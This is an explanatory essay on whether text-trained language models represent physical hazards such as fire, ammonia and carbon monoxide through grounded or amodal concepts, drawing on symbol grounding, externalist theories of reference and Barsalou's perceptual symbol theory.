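# Whether language models represent physical hazards through grounded or amodal concepts

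## Background on concepts, hazards and text-trained models

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. Some of these programs are text-trained, meaning that their developers trained them only on writing, with no images, sound or data from robots. Such models can produce sound advice about hazards, which are things or conditions that can injure a body. For example, a question about a pan of burning oil will probably get the correct advice to turn off the heat, slide a lid over the pan and keep water away from it. The model can produce this advice even though it has never received an image of a flame and has no body that a flame could burn.

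A language model may represent fire as a symbol with no sensory character, connected only to other symbols. Or people may have written so much about heat, light and pain that training on their writing builds something arranged like perception. Choosing between these possibilities requires some knowledge of what is inside a model and careful use of the word "grounded".

### How a text-trained model learns

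Training starts with a very large collection of text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) uses OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM as examples, each with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Models of this kind were trained on hundreds of billions of words, including millions of web pages, hundreds of thousands of books and all of English Wikipedia.

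A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It might cut "carbon monoxide" into "carbon", "mon" and "oxide". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. It then uses the vectors for a sequence of tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable.

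When a language model is trained on the sentence "The kitchen is full of smoke, so get everyone out", one of its tasks is to predict "out" from the words before it. The error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real next token, so a probability of 0.01 for "out" gives an error of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. As training lowers the error over billions of such cases, the parameters come to carry a great deal of information about which words follow "smoke". But the error depends only on how well the model predicts the text, not on smoke itself. A model could do well by tracking how fires behave or how people write about them, and training favours one over the other only where the two lead to different next words.

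Chatbots then go through fine-tuning, further training that aims to make their answers helpful, harmless and accurate. This training often uses people's judgements, and a rater who has burned a hand may well give a low score to bad advice about burns. The model still receives only text and scores, so a fine-tuned model can remain text-trained.

### Vectors, directions, layers and probes

Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "flame" and "blaze", end up with vectors that are close together. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the individual numbers in a vector usually have no readable meaning.

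A property often corresponds to a direction, which is a line through the space of vectors along which the property varies. To find where a vector falls on that line, you multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and add up the products. In an invented example with two numbers per word, "ice" is (2, 0), "bathwater" is (1, 3) and "flame" is (5, 2). Neither the first numbers nor the second put these words in order of temperature, but their positions along the direction (0.8, 0.6) are 1.6, 2.6 and 5.2, which run from coldest to hottest.

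The vectors pass through a stack of layers, or stages of computation, often dozens of them. Each layer updates a token's vector based on other tokens (only the earlier ones, in a model that predicts the next token). "Fire" enters the stack with the same vector in "smoke rose from the fire" and "the manager decided to fire", but after a few layers the two vectors have diverged. A claim about how a model represents fire therefore needs to specify the context and the layer.

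A probe is a simple function that a researcher fits to predict a property from a model's vectors. Suppose she writes a thousand sentences, half about dangerous situations and half about harmless ones, runs them through a model and saves each sentence's vector h at the twentieth layer. She then looks for a list of weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for the dangerous sentences and negative for the harmless ones, and tests the result on held-out sentences. If the probe sorts those well, the layer contains information that separates the two sets in an easily readable form. That information may be about danger, or it may reflect a superficial difference, such as more exclamation marks in the dangerous set, so a careful experimenter matches the two sets on such features first.

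Even a clean probing result doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) points out that without evidence of a causal link to behaviour, a sceptic can dismiss the structure a probe finds as a by-product. To get that evidence, researchers change the model's internal state and observe the effect on its output. In some of the experiments Pavlick reviews, such a change led a language model to treat a noun as a verb. In another, researchers edited a model's encoding of Pierre Curie's field to make it medicine, and the model's predictions about his professional achievements changed to match. Pavlick finds the overall trend encouraging but warns that the methods are very new and that each study deserves scrutiny.

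### Which systems count as text-trained

A model counts as text-trained if its training data were only text, whatever kind of input it receives in a test. GPT-3 and PaLM are text-trained models. Coelho Mollo and Millière class the later GPT-4 as a vision-language model because its training included images. One common way to train vision-language models is to have them predict which pairs of images and captions are genuine. This gives a photograph of a flame and the caption "a flame" similar vectors.

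Most of the leading models of 2026 take images as well as text. In a later blog post also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière remark that language models have become "more multimodal" (able to handle several kinds of input) since 2023. If a current model correctly describes the glow of hot iron in a text-only conversation, that ability may come from its training on pictures. Its successes are therefore weak evidence about what text alone can do. Its failures are more informative, because if a model trained on both text and images lacks some piece of sensory structure, text alone is unlikely to supply it.

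Testing what models learn from text alone requires older models, or smaller ones with known training data. Large models are often proprietary, as Pavlick notes, and outsiders must then rely on the developer's account of the training data.

### What a state is about, and what form it has

A concept is the information that a person or system uses to sort things into a kind and make inferences about that kind. A person's concept of fire includes that it needs fuel, that it spreads and that it hurts. A model's concept of fire is whatever internal states produce its uses of the word "fire". Calling these states a concept does not imply that the model understands or feels anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly hold that a system can have internal states that represent things without having a mind.

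An amodal symbol is a representation whose form is unrelated to how people perceive the thing it stands for. The written word "fire" is an example, because its letters don't resemble a fire's heat or light, and the French word "feu" has the same meaning with different letters.

In theories of concepts, simulation means partly re-running the perceptual, motor and bodily states a person had when they experienced what the concept refers to. On such theories, someone who reads "she grabbed the hot pan" faintly reactivates some of the brain states that go with feeling heat and pulling a hand away.

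Grounding is the troublesome word. Coelho Mollo and Millière found five senses of it in the literature, and two of them matter most for hazards. Referential grounding is the connection that makes a word or an internal state be about a particular thing in the world. Sensorimotor grounding is the connection of a concept to the senses and actions by which people detect and handle the thing. (The other senses concern links among words, agreement between speakers in a conversation, and links from words to a store of facts.)

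What a state refers to is a separate question from whether its form is amodal or sensory-like. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention that the word "Paris" refers to the city and that, arguably, a map of Paris does too. The map shares a layout with the city and the word does not, so they have the same reference but quite different forms. A state can also be richly visual without referring to anything that exists, as when a person pictures a dragon.

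"Grounded" and "amodal" are therefore not opposites, though writers often treat them as such. A text-trained model's internal state for fire might be about fire, because people who had experienced fires wrote the training text, and still be entirely amodal. The long dispute over whether reference passes from people to models in this way began with the symbol grounding problem (how a system's symbols can have meaning without a human interpreter to supply it). Resolving that dispute would not determine whether the model's state is amodal.

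Vectors may be amodal even if they are not arbitrary. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that vectors are not arbitrary in the way that the symbols of older AI programs typically were, since patterns of word use determine their positions. But "hot" and "cold" appear in much the same sentences, so training on text tends to give them similar vectors even though the sensations are opposites. For a model's states to be sensory-like, they need a further connection to sensation. For instance, the relations among its states for "lukewarm", "hot" and "scalding" might match the relations among the felt temperatures. Researchers can test for this kind of match, which is called a structural correspondence. It would still fall well short of simulation, which requires perceptual states to re-run, because a text-trained model never had any.

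A successful probe also doesn't settle whether a model's concepts are grounded or amodal. You can read which things are hot from a spreadsheet's "temperature" column, but its entries aren't sensory.

### Fire, ammonia and carbon monoxide

Three hazards make useful test cases because people sense them in very different ways. Fire affects nearly all the senses: people see the flames, hear the crackle, smell the smoke and feel the heat, first as warmth at a distance and then as pain. The concept of fire should therefore draw on the senses if any hazard concept does.

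Ammonia is a colourless gas found in some household cleaners and smelling salts. People detect it mainly by its sharp odour, though it also irritates the eyes, nose and throat. According to the *Public Health Statement for Ammonia* from the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), people can smell it in air above 5 parts per million. *Ammonia Refrigeration*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, gives an odour threshold of 20 parts per million and lists 300 as the level immediately dangerous to life and health. By either threshold, most people will notice the gas long before it reaches 300 parts per million. However, low levels may harm some people with asthma, and according to the US health agency CDC, long exposure may weaken a person's ability to sense the gas.

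ATSDR's *Public Health Statement Carbon Monoxide* (2012) describes carbon monoxide as a gas that has no colour, odour or taste and does not irritate. Burning fuel produces it, so it often comes from the same flame that a person can see and feel. CDC's *Carbon Monoxide Poisoning Basics* lists headache, dizziness, weakness, vomiting and confusion among the symptoms, which people often call "flu-like". Victims can therefore feel ill without having any sign that a gas is the cause. People who are asleep can die before they have any symptoms. More than 400 Americans die each year of accidental poisoning unconnected with fires, and more than 100,000 go to an emergency department. CDC therefore advises people to install detectors near every sleeping area.

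The senses can reveal a hazard indirectly, as one item in that guidance shows. The CDC warns that an odour from a gas refrigerator can mean the appliance is leaking carbon monoxide. Carbon monoxide has no odour, so the smell is a sign of a faulty appliance rather than the gas itself, and someone has to have told you what it means.

People therefore know carbon monoxide through testimony, instruments and effects, and they can still have a good concept of it. Rhee (2026) points out in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that people refer to electrons and to Napoleon without having perceived either. Even when people can see a thing, their concept of it may include more than its appearance. Pavlick cites research in which no observable property seemed to alter children's beliefs about what makes a raccoon a raccoon. A hazard concept is not simply a sensory concept, so if a model's state for carbon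 monoxide had no sensory character, that alone would not distinguish it from a person's concept.

However, someone who has never detected carbon monoxide has still had headaches, struggled for breath and heard an alarm, and can use those experiences to understand the warning, while a text-trained model has only the warning itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that indirect links of this kind can be enough for reference, but they still consider the models' complete dependence on them a substantial difference from the biological case.

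## Arguments about whether a model's words refer to real hazards

### A dictionary with no way out

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990, as an objection to the AI programs of the time. Those programs rearranged symbols using rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. A program might contain the symbol FIRE and a rule leading from FIRE to HOT, but the people who read its output had to supply the meaning. Harnad asked how a system's symbols could mean something in their own right.

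Harnad compared a purely symbolic program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up one string of characters leads only to more strings. This would be very hard for an adult who already speaks another language, though codebreakers have done something like it with ancient languages by relying on a language they knew and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, and a purely symbolic program is in that position.

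His proposed solution starts with the senses. An *iconic representation* is an internal copy of the pattern a thing makes on the sense organs. With copies of two flames, a person can judge how alike they look, but can't identify either as a flame, because such copies are too numerous and blend into copies of other things, such as lanterns and sunsets. Identifying a flame requires a *categorical representation*, which keeps only the features that distinguish flames from things the person might confuse with them. People learn most of these features from experience. Both kinds of representation are sensory and causally connected to the world, since light from the flame reaches the eye and changes something inside the person. The word "flame" then becomes the name of the category.

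Once some names have this footing, descriptions can do the rest. Suppose someone can recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra. Tell her that

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

and, in principle, she could identify a zebra the first time she met one. The new word inherits its grounding from its parts, and she can use it to build further words in the same way.

The same step for carbon monoxide might be

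"carbon monoxide" = "gas" & "comes from burning fuel" & "without smell" & "poisonous"

A ten-year-old has felt wind, blown up balloons, watched things burn, smelled dinner and been sick, and these experiences ground the words used to define "carbon monoxide". The word "without" in the definition needs no such grounding, because *Language writ large* (Harnad, 2025) treats words of that sort as having rules of use but nothing in the world to refer to. "Carbon monoxide" therefore inherits its grounding from the words that define it, as "zebra" did.

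A child can use a description of a zebra to recognise one, but she can't use a description of carbon monoxide to notice the gas, because human senses can't detect it. To identify it, she needs another fact, such as "it sets off this alarm", and then she recognises the sound of the alarm. If having a grounded concept of something requires being able to detect it with one's own senses, almost nobody has a grounded concept of carbon monoxide. If a concept can inherit grounding from the concepts used to describe it, people do have one. Their only advantage over a text-trained model is then that they have experienced things in the description, such as wind and sickness, and the model has not.

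### The octopus and the bear

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about language models, using a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how B would reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

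The octopus handles small talk well, because a passable reply only has to resemble earlier replies. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon out of them. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus has no idea what she means, since it can't connect her words with bears or sticks, and A would discover the deception at this point if the bear didn't kill her first.

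The story relies on two definitions. In Rhee's summary, form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth, and meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

The octopus could fail to help A with the bear for reasons other than a missing link between its words and things. Bender and Koller accept that the task also takes reasoning and inventiveness. The real B might know bears well and still have no idea what to do with two sticks, and nobody would conclude that B's word "bear" fails to refer to bears. The octopus has also learned from only two people's messages. Language models train on a large share of everything people have written, including plenty of advice about bears, and a current chatbot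 will usually give a sensible answer to a message like A's. Its training on images may help a little, but most of what people know about surviving bears is available in writing, so the story underestimated what learning from text can achieve.

Bender and Koller could respond that their argument doesn't depend on the quality of the octopus's advice, and that an octopus with more messages to study would only be a better mimic. But then its bad advice about the bear can't show that its words fail to refer, and the example doesn't support their claim about form and meaning. If they instead accept that good advice would show that the words refer, current models have gone a long way towards passing the test.

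The comparison with people is fairer when the hazard is less obvious. Suppose A writes that she has shut the windows and lit the stove, and that now her head aches and the dog won't wake up. If B answers "get outside now", it is because somebody once told him about carbon monoxide, and the octopus could have learned the same warning from messages on the cable. B's own headaches help him understand the warning, but they haven't put him in contact with the gas.

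Coelho Mollo and Millière also reject the sharp separation between form and meaning. People tend to mention events in the order they happened and to put words for related things close together, so the arrangement of words in a sentence such as "the pan caught fire, the alarm went off and we ran" partly matches the events. Such patterns occur throughout the training text, and the world helped to cause them. The octopus therefore receives more than form alone, but a further argument is needed to show that this gives its own states any meaning.

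### Five kinds of grounding

"The Vector Grounding Problem" begins its argument by distinguishing five senses of "grounding". Referential grounding links the word "fire" to actual fires, and sensorimotor grounding links it to representations of glow, heat and pulling a hand away. Relational grounding connects "fire" to "smoke", "fuel" and "burn" through inferences or patterns of use. Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing, as when an emergency operator asks whether the caller means a fire in the chimney or in the room. Epistemic grounding connects a word to a store of information, such as the entry for carbon monoxide in a database of poisons.

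They argue that only referential grounding connects words directly to the world. A link from "fire" to a stored image of flames joins one representation to another, and somebody still has to explain what makes the image about fire. If the answer is that the image resembles a flame, then the resemblance explains the connection to fire, and the link from word to image doesn't. The same question comes up for a database entry about carbon monoxide and for a conversation between two speakers. A web of related words doesn't answer it either, because indefinitely many webs could be internally consistent, and something outside the web has to select the one that fits our world.

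Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but he thinks the grounding problem remains unsolved. They disagree about whether models meet the requirements for reference. Those requirements come from philosophical theories of how any physical state, including a brain state, comes to be about something.

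### Causal history and training on feedback

According to the theories that Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and its history gave it the function of carrying that information. A system must also use the information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke in an empty forest doesn't represent fire for anyone, because no one is there to use the information, for instance to decide which way to run. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges sometimes respond where there is no edge, and this counts as an error because evolution selected those cells for detecting edges.

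Text-trained models plausibly meet the first requirement indirectly, since fires affect people, people write about fires, and the writing shapes the model. The paper illustrates such a chain with another hazard, enriched uranium. Most people have never been near it, but their thoughts still refer to it because of what others have told them. The paper treats the model as another link in the chain of testimony.

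The second requirement is harder to meet. Next-token prediction rewards a false sentence as readily as a true one if it came next in the training text. When a horror story falsely says that carbon monoxide smells of almonds, that sentence is still a correct prediction target. It is not obvious that anything in this kind of training gives the model's states the function of representing carbon monoxide accurately.

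In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model produces several answers to the same question, and people rank them according to norms that usually include truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict those rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Suppose the question is whether it is safe to run a petrol generator in a garage with the door open. The raters prefer the answer "no", because the exhaust can still poison people. Internal states that help the model reach "no" persist through training, and according to Coelho Mollo and Millière they persist because they carry information about the world. If the fine-tuned model later answers "yes", it has failed to perform a function it acquired in training, so its output misrepresents generators and is not just an unlikely string of words.

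One objection is that people set the target and decide what counts as success. Two readers made this point in comments under the blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière. Wolfgang Stegemann argued that meaning comes from the people who write the text, set the targets and interpret the output, and that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Wojciech Kryszak compared fine-tuning to the way engineers tune an ordinary automatic controller. Stegemann's point about understanding doesn't count against Coelho Mollo and Millière, who claim only that some of a model's states represent things. The fact that people run the training doesn't settle whether those states do. A handler who rewards a dog for finding explosives also sets the target and judges success, yet the dog's state of alert is plausibly about explosives.

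The example of the dog raises a narrower objection that is harder to answer. The handler rewards the dog according to whether the bag contains explosives, but a rater who reads an answer about generators usually has only the text and her own beliefs to go on. If most raters wrongly believe that opening the door makes it safe to run a generator in a garage, training will favour the wrong answer. The states that survive training may then have the function of matching raters' beliefs about carbon monoxide rather than tracking carbon monoxide itself. Where those beliefs are true, both functions lead to the same answers, and the training history doesn't determine which one the states acquired.

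Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a partial reply, noting that a representation can be wrong very often and still represent. Prey animals, for example, often flee from predators that aren't there because missing a predator is far more harmful than a false alarm. But real predators shaped this response through natural selection by killing prey that missed them too often, whereas generators shape a rater's choices only through what she has learned about them. The feedback argument is therefore stronger when raters check answers against measurements or reliable records than when they rank by impression.

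The paper also suggests, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough for a model's words to refer, even without feedback. A model trained only on the moves of the board game Othello develops internal states that track the board, apparently because tracking it is an efficient way to predict legal moves. This result doesn't carry over easily to fire, because text about fire includes thrillers, metaphors and bad advice, whereas the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal.

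### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Externalists about reference think that what a person's words refer to depends partly on things outside the person's head. If they are right, a model's words may refer to hazards even if the model has no history of its own of getting hazards right. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the classic example in 1975. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because others in his community could. He called this the division of linguistic labour. "Carbon monoxide" fits the pattern well, since householders who couldn't describe the molecule rely on chemists and alarm makers.

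The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen applied externalism to language models in a 2024 paper on whether the models' words refer. Their central point, as Rhee summarises it, is that the strings a model receives have "natural histories" of people using them to refer. If ants happened to trace "the house is on fire" in sand, the marks would have no connection with any house, whereas the same words in a model's output descend from many occasions on which people were talking about burning houses. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer. Rhee also describes a 2025 argument by the philosopher Steffen Koch that models can inherit reference for proper names and for "paradigm terms", roughly words like "gold" that people first attached to samples. His argument would probably cover "carbon monoxide", but it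 is less clear that it covers "dangerous".

In 1981 Putnam imagined a machine that could hold a conversation but had no sense organs, and he denied that its talk of apples referred to apples. He observed that two such machines could go on talking to each other even if the rest of the world disappeared. The machine has a causal link to apples through its programmers, but he judged that link too weak. Today's language models have a much richer link, through the writing of a very large number of people. Two of them could still discuss fire in a world where nothing burned, but two historians can discuss Napoleon, who no longer exists, and still refer to him, so insensitivity to the present state of the world can't be what rules out reference.

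A better question for the externalist is what a speaker must do to join the chain. On Saul Kripke's account, which Koch develops, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Naming your cat "Napoleon" breaks the chain to the emperor. It is unclear whether a text-trained model has such intentions, but training does push it to keep using words as its sources used them, which might be an adequate substitute. Accepting the externalist's argument depends largely on accepting that substitute.

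In a 2023 lecture, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that there could in principle be "pure thinkers", beings that think but have no senses, though there would be significant limits on what they could think about. He did not claim that language models think, only that their lack of senses doesn't show that they don't. The limits could be severe for hazards. A being without senses might understand that fire spreads between objects and destroys them, but be unable to think of heat in terms of how it feels.

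### Harnad's answer

The success of chatbots did not persuade Harnad that their words are grounded. In *Language writ large*, written as a dialogue with GPT-4, he distinguishes direct grounding, which comes from sensing things and acting on them, from indirect grounding, which comes from descriptions. Indirect grounding depends on direct grounding, because a learner can use a description only if she already has a grounding for the words in it.

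He illustrates direct learning with the example of a woman shipwrecked alone on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some of them toxic. She has to learn which ones are toxic by trial and error. Someone who already knew could spare her this by describing the toxic ones, provided that they shared a language and she knew what the words for the features referred to. Being told to avoid mushrooms with white gills would not help her if she did not know what white looks like.

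Harnad and his colleagues have also studied how many words a person would need to ground directly. They treat a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define, and look for the smallest set of words whose removal breaks every circle of definitions. In an invented dictionary, "smoke" and "heat" are each defined by "fire", "fire" by "smoke" and "heat", and "chimney" by "smoke". Removing "fire" breaks both circles, so a reader who knows fire from experience can work out "smoke" and "heat", and then "chimney" from "smoke". In real dictionaries the smallest sets contain about 1,000 words, and each dictionary has many such sets. Harnad warns that children don't learn language by grounding one of these sets and then reading definitions. They ground far more words than the minimum, and they sort things into kinds before they can name them.

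A text-trained model has grounded none of these words, however many definitions it has processed, so Harnad concludes that it lacks both direct and indirect grounding. It can still provide indirect grounding to users, much as a textbook can. A person who reads a chatbot's description of a toxic mushroom may gain a usable concept of it, though on Harnad's view the chatbot has none.

The comparison with people who refer to uranium without having encountered it has a weakness. These people have handled metal and felt ill, and they understand "uranium" through words such as "metal" and "ill". Their case shows that someone can refer to a particular thing without having encountered it, but not that a system could refer to everything without having encountered anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that the model depends entirely on other people, but they would deny that sensory experience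 is what makes a person's states about the world, because sensory states need an account of reference too. Harnad's account is that the things themselves cause the sensory states. Once both sides appeal to causes, they disagree about whether a causal chain that always passes through other people's words is enough for reference.

The externalists seem to have the better case on reference alone, because people ordinarily refer to things they know very little about. Harnad's requirement makes more sense as a condition for being able to recognise and handle a hazard. For him, categorising mushrooms means doing the right thing with each kind, and a person can refer to death caps without being able to do that.

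### Referential profiles

Rhee thinks both sides oversimplify reference by treating it as a link between one word and one thing. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, he instead proposes a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and habits of correction that together allow people to converge on the same thing. We can't inspect another person's mental images, so we judge whether she means carbon monoxide by how she uses the term, including whether she distinguishes it from carbon dioxide, draws the right conclusions about a blocked flue, and accepts correction when she calls it smelly.

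A person who has survived carbon monoxide poisoning has a profile of the gas that includes a remembered headache and perhaps some fear. Most people's profiles contain less, and a text-trained model's contains no perceptions or memories of events. It can still contain descriptions, inferences and patterns of correction, which training encodes as numerical relations across the model's parameters. Context determines which part of the profile becomes active, so "monoxide" activates associations with ventilation after "garage" and with oxygen in the blood after "haemoglobin". As indirect evidence, Rhee cites findings of internal features that correspond to particular entities and of directions related to emotions. He claims only that models may have a derivative form of reference that comes from human dealings with the world.

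The proposal makes reference a matter of degree, which suits carbon monoxide well, since even people's profiles of it differ so much. But if a profile consists largely of skilful use of words, any sufficiently fluent model will have much of one, and a sceptic such as Bender can object that Rhee has relabelled fluency as reference. To answer this, Rhee has to appeal to the history of the words. The profile therefore adds an account of how inherited reference might work inside a model, but Rhee still needs the externalist argument to establish that there is any reference to inherit.

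### Reference to fire without a sensory concept of fire

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a difficult question for Coelho Mollo and Millière about what a model gains from reference if reference is no evidence of understanding. One answer is that the model's statements about hazards can be true or false in their own right. If the garage is unsafe, "The garage is safe" would be a false claim about it, not merely a string that misleads people who read it as a claim. But whether a statement can be true or false has no bearing on whether the concept behind it is sensory.

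Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to argue that sensorimotor grounding isn't enough to make a model's states refer to the world. They imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have extremely rich sensorimotor grounding. Its state for "fire" would be linked to flicker, warmth and the movement of a hand pulling back. But it would have learned from recordings of other people's contact with the world, just as a language model learns from their writing, and its immediate task would still be prediction. By their criteria, its state for "fire" wouldn't refer to fire merely because it was sensory. They reach a similar verdict on CLIP, a real model that learned to match images with captions, because they see nothing in its training that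 would give its states the function of representing the world accurately.

Two models' words can also refer to the same hazards even if the models represent those hazards differently. Two text-trained models could have the same training data, the same raters and the same answers to every question about temperature. The first might represent "lukewarm", "hot" and "scalding" as points in order along a direction, and compare temperatures by comparing positions. The second might store separate facts, such as that hot is hotter than lukewarm and that scalding is hotter than hot. Every argument for reference in this debate applies equally to both models, because each argument depends on where the words came from, how people use them or what training rewarded. If one model's word "scalding" refers to scalding things, so does the other's. But only the first model has anything like the structure of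 felt temperature. Neither re-runs a sensation of heat, which people do according to the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's theory of concepts.

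## Theories of concepts as amodal symbols or as sensory simulation

### The amodal view

For most of recorded history, philosophers assumed that people think with something like faint copies of perception. Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, traces this assumption from Aristotle to Bertrand Russell and describes how cognitive scientists turned away from it in the mid-twentieth century. Drawing on logic and programming languages, they came to think of concepts as amodal symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn became leading defenders of this view.

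On the amodal view, perception and thought use different codes. When someone looks at a flame, her visual system enters a certain state, and a further process translates part of that state into the symbols of an inner language, which Fodor called the language of thought. Her reasoning then uses only the symbols. Her concept of fire might include a list such as

FIRE: needs fuel, needs oxygen, gives off heat, injures skin

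and her knowledge of an accident might have the form

BURN (agent = fire, object = hand)

The English words here are only labels for the inner symbols, which could take any form. The symbol for "scalding" need not resemble the symbol for "hot" any more than it resembles the symbol for "icy".

Amodal symbols explain well how people combine concepts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Similarly, someone who can think that a candle set fire to a curtain can think that a curtain set fire to a candle, because both thoughts contain the same symbols in different slots. People can also fill the slots to form thoughts that nobody has had before, such as that a fire has started in a refrigerator on the Moon.

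Symbols also support inference. A rule such as "if x is a fire in a closed room, x uses up the oxygen" applies to any x, including a fire a person has never seen. To use the rule, the person has to classify the particular thing in front of them as a fire, and that thought can be true or false. A photograph of a burning pan can't be true or false in this way, because it records the light from the pan without classifying anything. Abstract concepts cause no special difficulty, since a symbol for negligence can have the same form as the symbol for fire even though negligence has no colour or temperature.

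Barsalou, who once worked with amodal theories, accepted that any adequate theory of concepts must explain these abilities. But he objected that nobody had satisfactorily explained how the brain translates a perceptual state into an amodal symbol, or found much direct evidence that it does. He also argued that amodal theories are so flexible that they can explain almost any result after the fact. For instance, people take longer to compare pictures of two shapes when they have to mentally rotate one of them further. A theory on which people rotate something like an image predicts this, whereas an amodal theory needs an extra assumption to explain it.

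Some theorists attach perceptual memories to each amodal symbol, so that the symbol FIRE activates memories of flames. Barsalou replies that the symbol is then redundant, because the memories can represent the concept by themselves. His argument succeeds only if perceptual memories can combine, support inferences and represent abstract concepts without symbols, and he devotes most of his paper to arguing that they can.

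### How a simulator for fire develops

Suppose a child watches a campfire. Neurons in the sensory areas of her brain respond to the orange colour, the flicker, the crackle and the warmth on her face. On Barsalou's theory, her attention picks out part of this activity, such as the response to the flicker, and her memory stores a record of which neurons were active. Her memory leaves out most of the rest, such as the shape of the logs. The record isn't a picture and need not be conscious, so people with little or no mental imagery may still think with such records. She can also store records of her own body and feelings, such as the pain, the movement of pulling away and the fright if a spark lands on her hand.

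Over the following years she stores more records from candles, gas rings and bonfires. Her memory organises them by place and time, with smoke above the flame and the scrape of a match before the flare. Barsalou calls this organised store, together with the simulations it can produce, a *simulator*, and he holds that the concept of fire is this simulator.

When she later reads the word "fire", the simulator only partly reactivates the sensory areas that responded to real fires. "Campfire" may bring back the crackle and the warmth, while "chip-pan fire" may bring back a tall flame and the urge to step away. A simulation can also be inaccurate, because memory fills gaps and simplifies what she perceived.

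To replace amodal symbols, simulators have to represent new combinations and support inference, as the symbols do. Barsalou proposes that people treat a sentence as instructions for assembling simulations. "There is a fire in the lift" would lead a reader to simulate a fire inside a lift, even if she has never encountered a fire in one. Simulators support inference by adding what perception leaves out. If she sees smoke coming under a door, her simulator for fire may add flames behind the door and a hot handle, so she does not touch the handle.

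Abstract concepts are harder to explain through simulation. Barsalou relies mainly on people's ability to store records of their own mental states. He bases the concept of truth, for example, on the experience of finding that a simulation matches a perceived scene. He analyses anger as a blocked goal, an intense feeling and behaviour such as seeking revenge. A similar analysis of danger might combine a simulated sequence of events leading to injury with a record of fear. But success with a few cases doesn't show that the method extends to "negligence" or "carcinogenic", and Barsalou presents the general claim as a conjecture. He also leaves open how the brain determines whether a simulation matches what a person perceives. His paper makes a good case that perceptual records could serve the same functions as amodal symbols, but it doesn't show that they do.

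The two views differ in whether changing a representation's form changes what it represents. In Barsalou's example, tilting the word "CUP" on a page doesn't mean that the cup has tipped over, and he argues that amodal symbols are like words in this respect. Tilting a simulated cup, however, represents a tipped cup. Similarly, enlarging a simulated flame represents a larger or nearer fire.

### Mixed theories

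Brain imaging has shown that sensory and motor areas often become active when people read words, which seems to favour simulation. In 2008, the neuropsychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza suggested instead that a concept has an amodal core, from which activity spreads to the sensory areas. They compared this to Pavlov's dogs, which salivated when they heard a bell but did not recognise the bell by salivating. Similarly, a reader may not understand "fire" through activity in the brain's heat-sensing areas. On their theory, the sensory activity still enriches the concept when a person uses it.

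In 1999, Barsalou argued that if sensory reactivation were a by-product of using amodal concepts, researchers should often find patients who have lost a sensory ability but kept the knowledge that goes with it. He also cited experiments in which perceptual details affected verbal tasks. For instance, people listed different features for an object depending on whether part of it would be out of view. Such effects are easier to explain if people simulate the object, but they don't rule out an amodal core, which could set off a simulation that then influences the answer.

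Some of the behavioural evidence has also failed to replicate. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak found that people responded faster to sentences about transferring something towards or away from them when the response required a hand movement in the same direction. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025) describes a stringent replication attempt that did not find the effect, although the team included the original researchers. That team thought the result counted against this way of detecting sensory grounding, not against sensory grounding itself. But if the theory gives no strong reason to expect the effect, finding it would not have strongly supported the theory either.

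The hub-and-spoke model gives a role to both sensory and more general representations. Its spokes are brain areas that specialise in sights, sounds, movements, words and so on, and its hub, in the front of the temporal lobes, connects them. Much of the evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease that damages the hub region. Patients gradually lose their knowledge of things, whether researchers test them with words, pictures or sounds. This would be surprising if each kind of knowledge existed only in its own sensory area. For fire, the colour, the crackle and the word would each belong to a spoke, and the hub would let any of them bring back the others.

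The hub's states don't belong to any one sense, but whether they are amodal depends partly on the definition. When discussing space and time, Barsalou argues that representations shared by several senses are still perceptual if the brain uses them during perception. A text-trained model is a little like a hub connected only to the word spoke, so its states can't count as perceptual by this criterion.

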